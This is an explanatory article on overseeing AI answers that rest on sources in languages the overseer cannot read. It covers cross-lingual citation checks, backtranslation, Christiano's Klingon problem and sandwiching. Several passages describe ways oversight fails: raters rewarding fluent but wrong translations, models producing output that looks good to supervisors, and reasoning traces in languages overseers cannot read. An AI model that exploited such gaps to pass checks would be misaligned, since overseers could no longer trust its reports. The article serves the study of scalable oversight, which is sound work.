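# Human oversight of AI answers that rest on sources in languages the overseer cannot read

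## What it means to check an answer whose sources you cannot read

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person, the overseer, approves, rates or corrects what the system produces. The overseer needs some way to tell right answers from wrong ones, and for a factual answer this usually means checking its sources. A source here is any text the answer depends on, whether the system retrieved it to answer the question or learned from it in training. Language models work across many languages, so an answer in English may depend on Russian, Chinese or Arabic sources that the overseer cannot read.

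This difficulty is older than chatbots, since most people who use machine translation know only one of the two languages. Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Translation in the Hands of Many* that people who want the gist of a foreign text don't know the language of the original, while people who want to communicate don't know the language of the output. Much of the evidence about checking across languages therefore comes from translation research.

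### One lost negation, step by step

In this invented example, an analyst who reads only English works for a cargo insurer. She asks an AI system whether a certain grain terminal is loading ships again. The system searches a collection of news stories and returns a report of eight sentences, each citing a Russian, Chinese or Arabic story. One of them is "On Tuesday the ministry confirmed that the terminal had resumed loading." The sentence in the cited Russian story is "Во вторник министерство не подтвердило, что терминал возобновил погрузку", which means that on Tuesday the ministry did *not* confirm this. The report omits the word *не* ("not") but is otherwise correct.

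*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes the real evaluation that this set-up comes from, in which systems write English reports from Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian news. These systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they fetch documents for the question and have a language model write an answer from them, often with citations. Five steps separate the Russian story from the English sentence, and the analyst can see some of them much better than others.

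The system first uses a retriever, a program that scores stored texts for their relevance to the question, to pick a handful of documents out of perhaps millions. Without any Russian, the analyst can notice that most of the stories come from one outlet or are three months old, but she cannot notice a story that the retriever left out, such as a correction from the next day. The retriever may also make her task harder by ranking a Russian story above a version she can read. *MLAIRE* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 retrievers on collections that hold the same passage in several languages, and counted how often the version in the question's language scored above its translations. On a set with twelve languages, the retriever that was best at finding the right content ranked the question's language first only 52 percent of the time, while a much weaker one did so almost always. Real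 news seldom comes in twelve parallel versions, so these figures show a tendency of the retrievers, not how often an analyst misses a readable story.

Next the model reads the Russian text, a step that leaves her nothing to inspect. The model can already miss a "not" here. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked recent models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37 to 71 percent of cases, the models repeated their answer to the question without the "not", in this case Madrid. Few people would ask such a question, and the rates are a poor guide to ordinary news prose, but they show that models mishandle negation even when no translation is involved.

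The system may translate the Russian in a separate stage with its own output, or the model may write English directly from the Russian. If there is a separate stage, the analyst can read the translation and will notice a garbled passage or two sentences that contradict each other, but not a fluent sentence that says the opposite of the original. Such errors are rare. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, had six small open models translate 216 sentences, in affirmative and negated versions, among English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. The models preserved negation in at least 97 percent of translations from English and at least 93 percent of translations into English, the direction the analyst depends on. But if each negation independently had a 99 percent chance of being preserved, about one in ten reports resting on ten negated statements would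 still contain an error. At 93 percent, about half would. Larger commercial systems are probably closer to the better figure.

The model then states a claim, often by compressing a whole article into one sentence. At this step it drops hedges, states allegations as fact, or merges separate stories. If the system shows a translation of the relevant passage beside the claim, the analyst can compare the two in English and catch most of these errors, though she has to trust the translation. She can't catch any of them from the claim and a link alone.

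Finally, the system attaches a citation. The analyst can notice a missing citation, a dead link, or a photograph of the wrong harbour. She can often compare figures too, since Russian and Chinese newspapers mostly print numbers in digits she knows. But checking citation support, meaning whether the cited document states what the answer attributes to it, requires someone who reads the language. Lawrie and colleagues sent report sentences, paired with the documents they cited, to assessors who read the documents' language. The assessors marked each sentence as fully, partially or not supported. The sentence about the ministry would fail this check, although its citation leads to a real story from the right day about the right terminal.

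Language also affects which source a model cites. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) compares how accurately models cite the same document in English and in other languages, and reports that every model favoured English. The other versions were machine translations of English originals, which may account for part of the gap. If a model cites an English source, the analyst can read it, but the claim may still have come from the Russian story.

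### Adequacy and fluency

Translation research has two terms that help describe what went wrong here, adequacy and fluency. Adequacy is how fully a translation keeps the meaning of the original, and fluency is how natural the translation sounds. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, stress that the two require different evidence. A person can judge fluency from little more than the output, but must be able to read both texts to judge adequacy.

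Gain and colleagues count preserving the original's ambiguities as part of adequacy. Their example is "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", which leaves unclear whose proposal it was. A translation that specifies whose it was adds information that the original doesn't contain, and its reader sees a definite statement with no sign that the original was ambiguous.

The sentence about the ministry is fluent, and real translation errors can be just as fluent. In one example from *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), the Spanish "Subí al tercer piso" ("I went up to the third floor") became "Take it to the third floor". In another, a sentence about several small screens ("pantallas chicas") became one about several girls in glasses. A reader might question the girls in glasses, but probably not an instruction to carry something upstairs.

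Readers rely heavily on awkward wording to spot bad translations. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) starts from an experiment by Martindale and Carpuat in which users reacted strongly to disfluent translations but much less to fluent ones that did not fully convey the source's meaning. *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (Deng, Mehandru and colleagues, 2022) adds that good systems can make the problem worse, because trust grows with every smooth, correct translation and a smooth but wrong one does not reduce it. Users then over-rely on the system and accept wrong outputs.

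### Incoming and outgoing translation

Someone who distrusts a translation and cannot read one of the languages will often think of backtranslation, which means machine-translating the output back into the original language and comparing the result with the original. Whether this helps depends on which text the person can read. The overseer can read only the original in outgoing translation, and only the translation in incoming translation.

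The distinction has several names in the literature. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, separates uses of machine translation by whether the user is the author or the reader. Zouhar and Bojar (2019), in *Outbound Translation User Interface Ptakopět*, distinguish outbound translation, where the author is responsible for producing a correct message in the recipient's language, from gisting, where the recipient is responsible for interpreting a foreign message correctly.

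Suppose the analyst writes to a Russian shipowner, "We do not insure vessels over thirty years old", and the machine drops the "not". The backtranslation is "We insure vessels over thirty years old", and she can see that it contradicts her own sentence. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to pass on. Those who saw a backtranslation made better decisions with it than without it. But in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, by Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), English speakers composed messages in Czech or Estonian, and backtranslation made them more confident without improving the messages.

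Round-trip translation can mislead even the author of a text. Somers found that a free translation service turned "tit for tat" into meaningless Portuguese and then back into "tit for tat", because the two errors cancelled out. In another case, an acceptable Italian sentence came back as garbled English, which would have led the author to blame the Italian. Somers then ran four texts through five free systems and scored the forward and return translations by their word overlap with a reference text. The scores had practically no correlation (r = −0.04). Such failures are probably rarer now, since the systems of 2005 were crude by present standards, but errors can still cancel out.

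The analyst has to check an incoming translation, and she can read the English sentence but not the Russian one. If she translates the English back into Russian, she gets a second Russian sentence without *не*, but she would need to know Russian to compare it with the first. In a letter-by-letter comparison, the missing *не* would be one difference among many harmless ones because, as Somers observes, not even two human translators would return the original word for word.

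She might also translate the new Russian sentence back into English. She would get the same claim as in the report, that the ministry confirmed the resumption on Tuesday. The two match because both translations started from the faulty English sentence and neither used the original story. This is worse than no check, since it may well leave her more confident.

To learn anything about the error, she has to go back to the original. She could have a second system translate the Russian story, which works to the extent that the two systems make different mistakes. She could also use automatic quality estimation (QE), which scores a translation against its original without a human reference. Failing that, she needs someone who reads Russian. Most experiments with human participants, like those of Ki and Zouhar, concern outgoing translation, so applying their results to her position requires care.

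### Documents, learned facts and reasoning traces

The analyst can send a retrieved document to a translator, but she has no document to send when an answer rests on facts the model learned in training. Suppose she asks how much grain the terminal handles in a year, and the system answers without searching. The figure may well come from Russian web pages in the training data, but ordinarily no record links the answer to any of them. If she asks for a source, the system may supply one, possibly even a genuine one, but it found or composed that source afterwards, so the source does not show where the figure came from. She can only look for an independent document that gives the figure, which amounts to researching the question again.

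An answer can also depend on another language through its reasoning trace, the intermediate text that many current models write before they answer. This text belongs to the particular answer, and a bilingual reader could read it. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, gave six open models difficult questions in eleven languages and told them which language to reason in. On competition mathematics, a 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek's R1 used the requested language in only 46 percent of cases. It nearly always wrote English when told to reason in French, and mostly wrote Chinese when told to reason in Japanese. When the researchers started the trace in the requested language, the model kept to it 98 percent of the time, but its accuracy fell from 26 to 17 percent.

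These results are better for overseers who read English than for readers of some other languages. When told to reason in English, the same model almost always did, although about 7 percent of its traces for Chinese questions were in Chinese. When the researchers asked for reasoning in French, Japanese, Thai or Swahili, they found a clear mismatch between the requested language and the language of the traces, and the stray traces were in English or Chinese. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) still describes models that revert to English or Chinese in their intermediate steps.

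Asking the model to answer again in a language the overseer can read does not recover the original reasoning trace. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that traces differ in quality and content between languages. An English rerun is therefore evidence of how the model reasons in English, which may not be how it reached the original answer.

### The user, the auditor and the rater

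The analyst is a user who has to act on the one answer in front of her, and she loses the means of telling whether it is right. She may still know from her work that the ministry denied the same rumour last week, and she can put off the decision or pay for an hour of a Russian speaker's time if the cargo is worth it.

An auditor examines how a system behaves over many answers, perhaps for its developer or a regulator. A single unreadable sentence matters less to an auditor, who can send a sample of answers to bilingual readers. The greater loss is that the auditor cannot browse citations, logs and reasoning traces for anything that looks wrong and then decide what to examine more closely. Machine translation of the whole archive would make browsing possible again, but a fluent translation may smooth over the oddities the auditor is looking for. Qi and colleagues hold that users may find reasoning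 traces useful for oversight only in their own language. But an auditor who makes the system reason in a language they can read is no longer examining the system as it normally runs.

A rater compares or scores answers, and the developer trains the model on those judgements. A rater who cannot read Russian might compare two reports about the terminal, one stating that the ministry confirmed loading had resumed, the other that the ministry did not confirm this and the state of the terminal is unclear. The first is wrong, but it answers the question, reads well and has a citation, so the rater may reasonably prefer it. The developer then trains the model towards answers of that kind, and the mistake reaches people who never saw either report. The analyst will probably find out about the terminal when a ship fails to load, but a rater seldom learns how an answer turned out and so keeps judging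 answers by the same features.

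## The theory of human feedback on text the human cannot read

A developer who doubts a rater's judgement of a report on Russian news can ask someone who reads Russian. In 2020 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, described a case in which there is nobody to ask. A language model trains on a great deal of text in English and in Klingon, which stands for any alien language. No text exists in both languages, and nobody speaks both. The model becomes fluent in each by learning to predict the next word. To predict Klingon sentences so well, it must have learned much of what they mean, and it can express ideas in English, so it ought to be able to translate. Christiano asked how anyone could train it to translate as well as it can.

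The model could give an explanation instead of a finished translation, for example that a phrase is an idiom for great uncertainty, or that a word names a small animal, familiar to Klingon speakers and perhaps like a frog. Researchers already had methods for learning translation from texts that are not translations of each other. But Christiano saw no real reason to think that these methods used everything a model had learned, and they gave it no way to express uncertainty or explain a difficult expression to a user.

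### Why the rater cannot reward the better translation

Developers usually train a model on raters' choices through reinforcement learning from human feedback. A second model, the reward model, learns from many choices between two answers to predict which one a rater would prefer. The developer then trains the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose a model offers two translations of a Klingon sentence, "The captain wished the crew great success" and "The captain wished the crew minor success". A rater who can't read Klingon can see that both are good English. They may choose the first because they think captains usually wish their crews great success, but they would make the same choice if the second were correct. Hiring more raters doesn't help. They all have similar expectations about captains, so they would probably agree with one another, and developers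 normally take agreement as a sign of good data.

Debate is one proposed way to help raters who know less than the model. Two copies of the model argue for opposing answers, and a human judge decides between them. This works best when the debaters can narrow a large disagreement to a small one. For example, if they disagree about the total of a long account, one can point to the line the other added wrongly, and the judge only has to check that line.

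Christiano argued that a dispute over the meaning of "qapla" does not narrow down in this way. The debaters could cite passages that contain the word, but each passage is weak evidence, so the judge would have to average over many. To weigh even one, the judge needs to know what the rest of the passage means, and the debaters may disagree about that too. The model may also be unable to cite the right passages, just as a fluent Spanish speaker cannot list the documents that taught them what a word means.

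Averaging over many passages can matter a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that the passages are independent and each is 1.2 times as likely if "qapla" means great success as if it means minor success. Five passages then give odds of about 2.5 to 1 for great success, and the other debater can look for five that favor minor success. Fifty passages give odds of about 9,000 to 1. A model that has learned from all fifty can therefore be nearly certain of the meaning, while a judge who hears about only five cannot settle it.

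### The helper model

In Christiano's tentative remedy, the developer trains a helper model that explains Klingon phrases in English. A person reads a Klingon passage with the helper's explanations and predicts the next word. The developer can check these predictions against the passage, whereas there is no answer key for translations. The developer trains the helper to make the person's predictions as accurate as possible. A rater then uses the same helper to judge proposed translations, and the developer trains the translator on those judgements.

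The method comes from Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020), which states it in general terms. Let Z be a set of background claims, in this case everything the helper would tell a person about Klingon. Let x be a passage and y the word that follows it. The developer searches for the Z that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

where the sum runs over all the passages. Prior(Z) is how probable a person finds the claims before seeing how well they predict. P(y | x, Z) is the probability that a person who accepts the claims gives to the word that actually follows. The person looks at one passage at a time, and the sum does the averaging that a judge in a debate cannot do.

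The second term on its own would reward a useless helper. If the helper told the person the next Klingon word each time, the person would predict every word correctly but learn nothing about what the words mean. One reader raised this problem with a list of fruit in which the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple". The helper could state the word or say that the text discusses a spiky fruit that goes on pizza, and the person would predict correctly either way. Only the prior penalizes such helpers, and Christiano conceded that the scheme depends on getting it right, because otherwise the helper could be just another copy of the Klingon model. He knew of no credible way to specify that prior and called the whole scheme a vague hope.

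*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* uses photographs of dogs to show what a good prior would contribute. Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, so the rule "many white pixels in the bottom half means husky" fits these photographs as well as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf". A person finds the second rule much more believable, and it still works when a husky stands on grass. But according to the same essay, words may not be able to express everything a model knows. For example, written instructions that let a blind person label photographs would have to go through each image pixel by pixel. Christiano raised a similar worry in replies to comments on his own post, that Z might have to look much like the weights of a neural network and that the method might only reframe the original problem.

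Other readers of the Klingon problem suggested simpler schemes. In one, two debaters each write a complete English–Klingon dictionary, and the judge draws a random Klingon passage and decides which dictionary is more useful for understanding it. The debaters don't know which passage will be drawn, so they can't write a misleading entry just for that passage. The reader who proposed this warned that a debater might still manipulate the judge. Christiano thought the scheme was essentially the same as the helper model. He would replace the dictionaries with a model that answers questions, since a person with a Spanish dictionary is a mediocre translator, and he would measure help by how well the judge predicts the next word. He also acknowledged that translation might need only a crude prior, roughly that a helper should mostly explain what terms mean, and that his post had been a little too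 pessimistic about this case.

Another suggestion was to have the model complete a sentence such as "The researchers analysed the Klingon phrase and concluded it roughly means". Christiano replied that this would at best predict what human researchers would conclude after studying Klingon, which may be less than the model knows.

### From Klingon to Russian

Many people read both Russian and English, so for Russian the difficulties are mainly cost, coverage and speed. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of language models as judges of translation, had three experts independently annotate each segment, with a median time of 14 minutes per segment. At that rate, 1,000 segments would take the three experts about 700 hours in total. Assessors who had the same training materials but had not passed the experts' selection test took 5 minutes, and an earlier project that the study cites needed only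 about 68 seconds. Quick checks are affordable much more often than careful ones, but even they are too slow for somebody who wants a chatbot's answer now.

*Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025), which covers translation from English and Hindi into 13 Indian languages, notes that many people can judge a text in the target language but bilingual evaluators are scarce, especially for less common language pairs. It adds that an evaluator's native command of the target language is not a reliable sign of how well they know the source language. A developer who hires "bilingual" raters for a small language may therefore get people who have some of the overseer's difficulty in reading the source.

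For some languages there may be no bilingual speaker to hire. The extreme case is animal communication, which has prompted theoretical work on translating without bilingual speakers. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022) relies on a prior over what the speaker might plausibly say. "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" is a more likely English sentence than "I just ate a giant squid", but the squid sentence is more likely after the words "A sperm whale said". If most wrong translations are implausible, the prior can rule out some of the errors a bilingual speaker would catch.

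*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes a test of translators that needs only the English output. The translator translates a conversation one turn at a time, and the evaluator measures how often the translated turns make more sense in their original order than in a shuffled one. A translator that invents fluent sentences should do badly, because sentences invented separately would follow from one another only by chance. In experiments on constructed languages and on human languages with little data, the test's scores correlated highly with scores based on reference translations.

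This is a partial answer to the Klingon problem, because it can be used to distinguish a working translator from one that makes things up. It would probably not help the insurance analyst with her report on the grain terminal, since it is plausible either way whether a ministry confirmed that loading has resumed. A story that has lost one "not" also makes nearly as much sense in order as the correct version. Plausibility tests are best at finding translators that are wrong nearly everywhere, so they are poorly suited to the single error made by the analyst's otherwise good translator.

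There can also be too much text to check, even in a language with many bilingual readers. Suppose a system draws on ten million Russian sentences and bilingual readers find no errors in a random sample of 300. At the usual 95 percent confidence, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent, or 100,000 wrong sentences, and the analyst would have learned almost nothing about whether the one sentence she needs is among them.

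Even overseers who can read the language face the full Klingon problem when a model's knowledge rests only on patterns across many texts. Suppose a model has read thousands of Russian port notices and concludes that closures "for technical reasons" at a certain terminal usually mean a military shipment. A Russian speaker can read any of the notices and confirm the translation, but none of them mentions a shipment. Checking the conclusion requires comparing the notices with other records of what happened at the port. Christiano thought such cases would become common as models learned things no person knows, and that developers could not then solve the problem by hiring more knowledgeable contractors.

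### Sandwiching

Researchers can study this problem using languages that people do read, because they can leave bilinguals out of training and bring them in afterwards. This is an instance of sandwiching, which *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed as a way to study the supervision of models that know more than their supervisors. The researcher picks a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group then tries to get the model to perform as well as it would under the more capable group's supervision. In one of Cotra's three examples, people fluent in both English and French train a model to translate, and then people who know only one of the languages, perhaps with a dictionary, try to match the result.

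A commenter on Cotra's post warned that such projects may produce output designed to look good to human supervisors without being good. Cotra agreed that this was a major problem and endorsed the rule that the experts stay entirely out of the training. The commenter also compared the task to drawing up a contract when the business owner knows no law and the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants, and argued that people have faced that problem for centuries without finding a good solution.

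*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simplified version of the experiment. The non-experts answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chat model that was often wrong. One set of questions came from specialised exams (the MMLU benchmark). The other (QuALITY) concerned stories of about 5,000 words, which participants could not read in full within the five-minute limit. Existing answer keys replaced the experts.

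On the exam questions, people alone scored 57 percent, the model at its best 66 percent, and people using the model 75 percent. On the stories, the figures were 49, 67 and 77 percent. Only four people per task were counted in these results. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group, who had done better than the model without help. They also showed participants the correct answer after every question, and no real overseer would have those answers.

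The participants' methods matter more for foreign-language sources than the averages do. On the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the text. With a Russian article, the analyst may be able to find the quotation, but she can't tell what it means. The exam questions came with no text to consult, so participants asked the model the same thing in several ways and looked for inconsistencies, which the analyst can also do. But when the group's combined vote on an exam question had the highest confidence level, the answer was right only 81 percent of the time, and Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims that sounded confident and plausible.

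A sandwiching test for the analyst's situation would use overseers who read only English and a system that reports on Russian news. The overseers could question the system, compare several translations or use automatic scores, and would correct the system until they were satisfied. Bilingual readers would then compare its reports with the Russian stories and with reports from a system that bilinguals had supervised throughout. This would show how often the overseers were satisfied with a system that was still wrong.

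Bowman and colleagues bar non-experts from using anything the experts have written, a rule that would be hard to keep here because most translation systems were trained on translations by bilingual people. A strict experiment would be closer to the Klingon example, but it would have to rule out nearly every translation tool the analyst might use. A looser one would be closer to her real position, but it would test monolingual judgement combined with stored bilingual work.

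Christiano (2021), in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, proposed a related experiment with French. Overseers who know only English train a model to answer questions about French sentences, but only questions they can check with a grammar book or a dictionary. Bilingual speakers then grade its answers to other kinds of questions, such as whether the writer sounds angry or sad. The model uses tone to predict French text, so it has some knowledge of tone. The experiment tests whether it will report that knowledge after training on grammar and definitions alone. Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at perhaps 50 percent. A critic in the comments on the proposal put the chance of a negative result above 80 percent.

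Christiano knew of nobody planning to run the experiment, and nobody seems to have published a full run of it, or of Cotra's translation example, since. *Ouvia* (2026) has a fairly similar design. Two people role-play a conversation through a speech translation system, starting from a recorded passage of 40 to 60 words that contains names or quantities, and a bilingual validator independently checks the translation. But the study measures how usable the system is for conversation, and the two speakers do not try to supervise or improve it.

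### How raters can train a model towards fluency

The Klingon rater's difficulty affects ordinary training. If raters see only the English output, the reward model learns to score the English text alone. It gives "the ministry confirmed that the terminal had resumed loading" the same score whether or not the Russian sentence contains *не* ("not").

Training on that score need not ruin a good translator, because developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. In the standard mathematical treatment, the trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to the starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model keeps the "not" 90 percent of the time, so the odds of a correct translation are 9 to 1. If raters prefer the definite statement and its reward is higher by β, the odds fall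 to about 3.3 to 1, and the model drops the "not" 23 percent of the time instead of 10. When the ministry has confirmed the news, the same training makes the correct translation more likely, so the damage may not show up in average quality.

This argument is an inference. Measuring the size of the effect would require a study that trained a translator on output-only ratings and had bilinguals assess adequacy before and after. The nearest evidence comes from summarisation. Cotra describes work by Stiennon and colleagues (2020), who trained a model to summarise Reddit posts from human comparisons. When they optimised too hard against the learned reward, the summaries became repetitive and sometimes offensive, and a penalty for departing from human examples reduced the problem. However, raters can spot repetition in a summary, unlike the missing "not".

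Researchers have collected output-only ratings of translations. *Multilingual KokoroChat* (2026) translated Japanese counselling dialogues with several language models and an ensemble method that combined their outputs. Evaluators, including five native speakers of Chinese for the Chinese versions, chose between translations of the same utterance by naturalness and fit with the preceding dialogue, without seeing the Japanese. The study used these choices to compare systems, not to train one. Training on them would reward a translation that suits the conversation even if the counsellor had said something else. *On Systematic Style Differences between Unsupervised and Supervised MT* (2021) measured fluency and adequacy separately, with professional translators rating fluency without the source sentence and adequacy with it.

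In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025), however, four professional translators rated translations and marked errors with and without the source text, and the outcomes were comparable. Many translation errors are visible in the output, such as a pronoun that refers to nobody or a sentence that contradicts the one before, and a professional with enough context will notice them. Training on output-only ratings could therefore improve adequacy for a while by reducing these visible errors. But the remaining errors would increasingly be ones that cannot be detected from the output alone, and comparable ratings overall do not show that the translators caught these.

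Stricter raters might push this limit back. In his French proposal, Christiano suggested training the model to give plausible answers even to questions the overseers cannot check, and penalising answers that contradict each other. He argued in the comments that fewer kinds of wrong answer pass as the checks become more demanding, until telling the truth may be the easiest way to pass. His critic replied that a coherent model could still often be inaccurate, and that training for plausibility had so far produced plausible answers that were not always correct.

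Whether further questions can expose the error about the ministry's statement depends largely on how the error arose. If the model read the story correctly but wrote the more pleasing sentence, its answers about waiting ships or the port's own announcement may contradict that sentence. If it overlooked *не* when it read the story, its other answers may rest on the same misreading and show no contradiction.

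## Tests of whether cited foreign-language sources support the answer

The insurance analyst cannot tell whether the Russian story about the grain terminal supports the sentence that cites it, but someone who reads Russian can check in a few minutes. A team of such readers can check thousands of sentences. Since 2023, researchers have used such teams to measure how often a source in one language supports the sentence that cites it in another. They have also compared the readers' verdicts with those of two cheaper substitutes, language models and people who read only a machine translation.

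### Short answers in five languages

In *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering*, Muller, Wieting and colleagues (2023) tested CORA, a system that takes a factual question in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian or Telugu, retrieves a few Wikipedia passages in any language, and writes an answer of a few words. Each of the roughly 10,000 examples in their dataset, XOR-AttriQA, contains a question, CORA's answer and one of the passages. Three raters judged whether the passage supported the answer, and the label was decided by majority vote.

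The researchers first looked at answers that exactly matched the reference answer. CORA writes its answers from retrieved passages, so they expected nearly all of these to have support. But only 53.1 percent of the correct Japanese answers had support in any of those passages. The figure was 67.5 percent for Russian and 93.1 percent for Telugu, the highest of the five languages. Some of the unsupported answers were lucky guesses, especially on yes-or-no questions. Others came from passages that lacked a necessary fact. For example, when asked for the mother tongue of the Marma people, CORA correctly answered "Burmese", but its passage described the Burmese language without mentioning the Marma. An overseer who knows that an answer is right therefore still knows little about whether the cited passage supports it.

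CORA is small by present standards, and its error rates are a poor guide to current models. The comparison between two groups of raters is more relevant today. Speakers of the question's language judged the examples in that language, with machine translations of any English passages. English-speaking raters judged the examples entirely in English, so they read a Russian passage, for example, in machine translation. This is incoming translation, so the second group was in the overseer's position.

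The two groups reached different verdicts on 4.1 percent of examples in Telugu, 7.5 percent in Russian and 10.5 percent in Finnish. Individual raters in the first group disagreed with their own group's majority in 8 to 14 percent of cases, so any effect of the language barrier was hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement between raters. Muller and colleagues also checked the data by hand and found no disagreements caused by translation errors.

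The researchers found one disagreement between raters that probably came from background knowledge. To the question "How many countries are there in the United States of America?", CORA answered "50". The passage described the United States as a country composed of 50 states. English-speaking raters accepted it as support, while Telugu speakers, who read the same passage in Telugu, did not. The researchers suggest that people who know the country well read the question loosely. A careful overseer would probably side with the Telugu speakers, since the passage doesn't mention 50 countries.

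These results are encouraging for someone who must rely on translations, but the raters' task was easy. The answer is usually a name, a date or a number, and the rater only has to find it in the passage. A program that simply checked whether the answer's text appeared in the passage agreed with the raters 86 to 90 percent of the time. The analyst, however, has to judge a full sentence, in which a single "not" can reverse the meaning. CORA's answers also rarely depended on a foreign source. Only 0.3 to 4.0 percent were supported by an English passage but by none in the question's own language.

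Muller and colleagues also tried to improve the citations with an attribution detector, a model that predicts whether a passage supports an answer. CORA's top-ranked passage supported its answer in 25.8 percent of cases, averaged over the five languages. After the detector re-ranked the passages by how likely each was to support the answer, the top one did so in 36.8 percent of cases. In Japanese the share rose from 11.8 to 29.1 percent. Re-ranking could not have raised the average above 41.3 percent, because none of the passages supported the remaining answers. Like the English-speaking raters, the detector worked from English translations of the questions, answers and passages.

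### How assessors shared out four languages

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, extended such tests to whole reports. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which systems wrote English reports from news in Chinese, Persian or Russian. Four teams submitted 17 runs per language, a run being the full set of reports from one version of a system. Assessors judged whether the cited documents supported each sentence. The highest share of supported sentences in any run was 0.840 for Chinese, 0.919 for Persian and 0.874 for Russian. All three scores came from one team's systems, whose labels include the name GPT-4o. The lowest share in each language was below 0.16, so system design made a large difference even when the systems had the same documents.

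The 2025 RAGTIME track, which supplied the set-up for the analyst's example, replaced the single foreign language with a mixture. Its collection holds just over a million news stories in each of Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Each request explains who wants the report and why. In one, an archaeologist leading an expedition asks about theories of how Machu Picchu was built. Systems wrote a short report of up to 2,000 characters and a long one of up to 10,000. People assessed only the short reports because assessing the long ones would have cost too much.

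Each assessor read English and one of the other three languages, and they worked in pairs to write requests that stories in at least two languages could answer. While writing these requests, an assessor might search for material in a language they did not know by reading machine translations, much as the analyst would.

After the teams submitted their runs, the organisers pooled documents that the systems had retrieved or cited and divided them by language. Assessors marked the useful passages in the stories they could read and translated the important facts into English, so that a colleague could use them without seeing the story. One person could then decide what a good report should contain and write it as English questions and answers, called nuggets. Each request had 16 nugget questions on average. Because the nuggets and reports were both in English, any assessor could later check whether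 a report contained the nuggets. Only the citation check used the original stories, and the organisers split it by language again.

This arrangement lets many people use one bilingual reader's work. But a mistranslated fact would enter the answer key, and colleagues who cannot read the story would have no reason to question it.

### The strict rule and the missing labels

Lawrie and colleagues count a sentence as supported only if every document it cites fully supports it on its own. Suppose the analyst's report includes the sentence "The terminal reopened on Tuesday, and twelve ships were waiting," with a Russian story cited for the reopening and a Chinese story for the ships. Both stories may be accurate, but each supports only half of the sentence, so it counts as unsupported. The organisers chose this rule because the label "partially supported" doesn't record which part lacks support.

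The rule suits an overseer who wants to open any one link and find the whole claim there, but it penalises sentences with several citations. If a sentence has three citations and each independently has a 90 percent chance of fully supporting it, the sentence passes only 73 percent of the time. The score is therefore lower than the share of sentences that are true, and even lower than the share that the cited documents support when taken together.

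The human scores also include verdicts from a model. The check needed 25,032 verdicts on pairs of a sentence and a document, but an error in assigning the work left 7,961 of them without an assessor, so the organisers had GPT-5 Mini judge those pairs. On 1,000 pairs that people had already judged, the model had a precision of 0.815 and a recall of 0.814, or roughly one disagreement in five. The organisers found similar agreement when they rechecked a small sample of the assessors' own verdicts.

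A model supplied almost a third of the verdicts behind the "human" scores. To see how much these mattered, Lawrie and colleagues recomputed the scores with all of them set to "supported", and again with all of them set to "not supported". The published scores ranked the runs almost exactly as the "not supported" version did, and much less like the "supported" version. The researchers conclude that the model was very strict, meaning that it seldom accepted a citation.

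### Human and automatic scores

The organisers also scored all the reports with Auto-ARGUE, a program that asks a language model, here a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, yes-or-no questions about each sentence. It implements the ARGUE framework from *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, Yang and colleagues, 2024). The framework rewards a sentence for a correct nugget with a citation that supports it. It penalises citations that do not support their sentence and sentences that lack a needed citation.

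Walden, Mason and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-ARGUE*, tested the program on the 51 runs of the 2024 pilot. Its ranking of the systems agreed well with the assessors' ranking, especially on citation support. As *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) points out, those results still relied on nuggets written by people, so the evaluation was only partly automatic. A good ranking also doesn't show whether the scores themselves are too high, because a judge that added 0.3 to every system's score would still put the systems in the right order.

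In RAGTIME, the automatic scores for citation support were far above the human ones. The table shows selected runs on the short reports. Two of them are research agents. Their records, NIST's *gptr_nt_q3d3_mt* (2025) and NIST's *lg_nt_4q12r3l_mt_c* (2025), describe systems that search, take notes on the most useful documents and then write. The first uses gpt-researcher, an open framework for "deep research" reports, and the second uses LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents.

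| System | Sources | Automatic score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crucible (Johns Hopkins), best run | Four languages | 0.934 | 0.643 |
| Organisers' baseline | Four languages | 0.771 | 0.550 |
| Agent using gpt-researcher | Four languages | 0.865 | 0.524 |
| Agent using LangGraph | Four languages | 0.902 | 0.487 |
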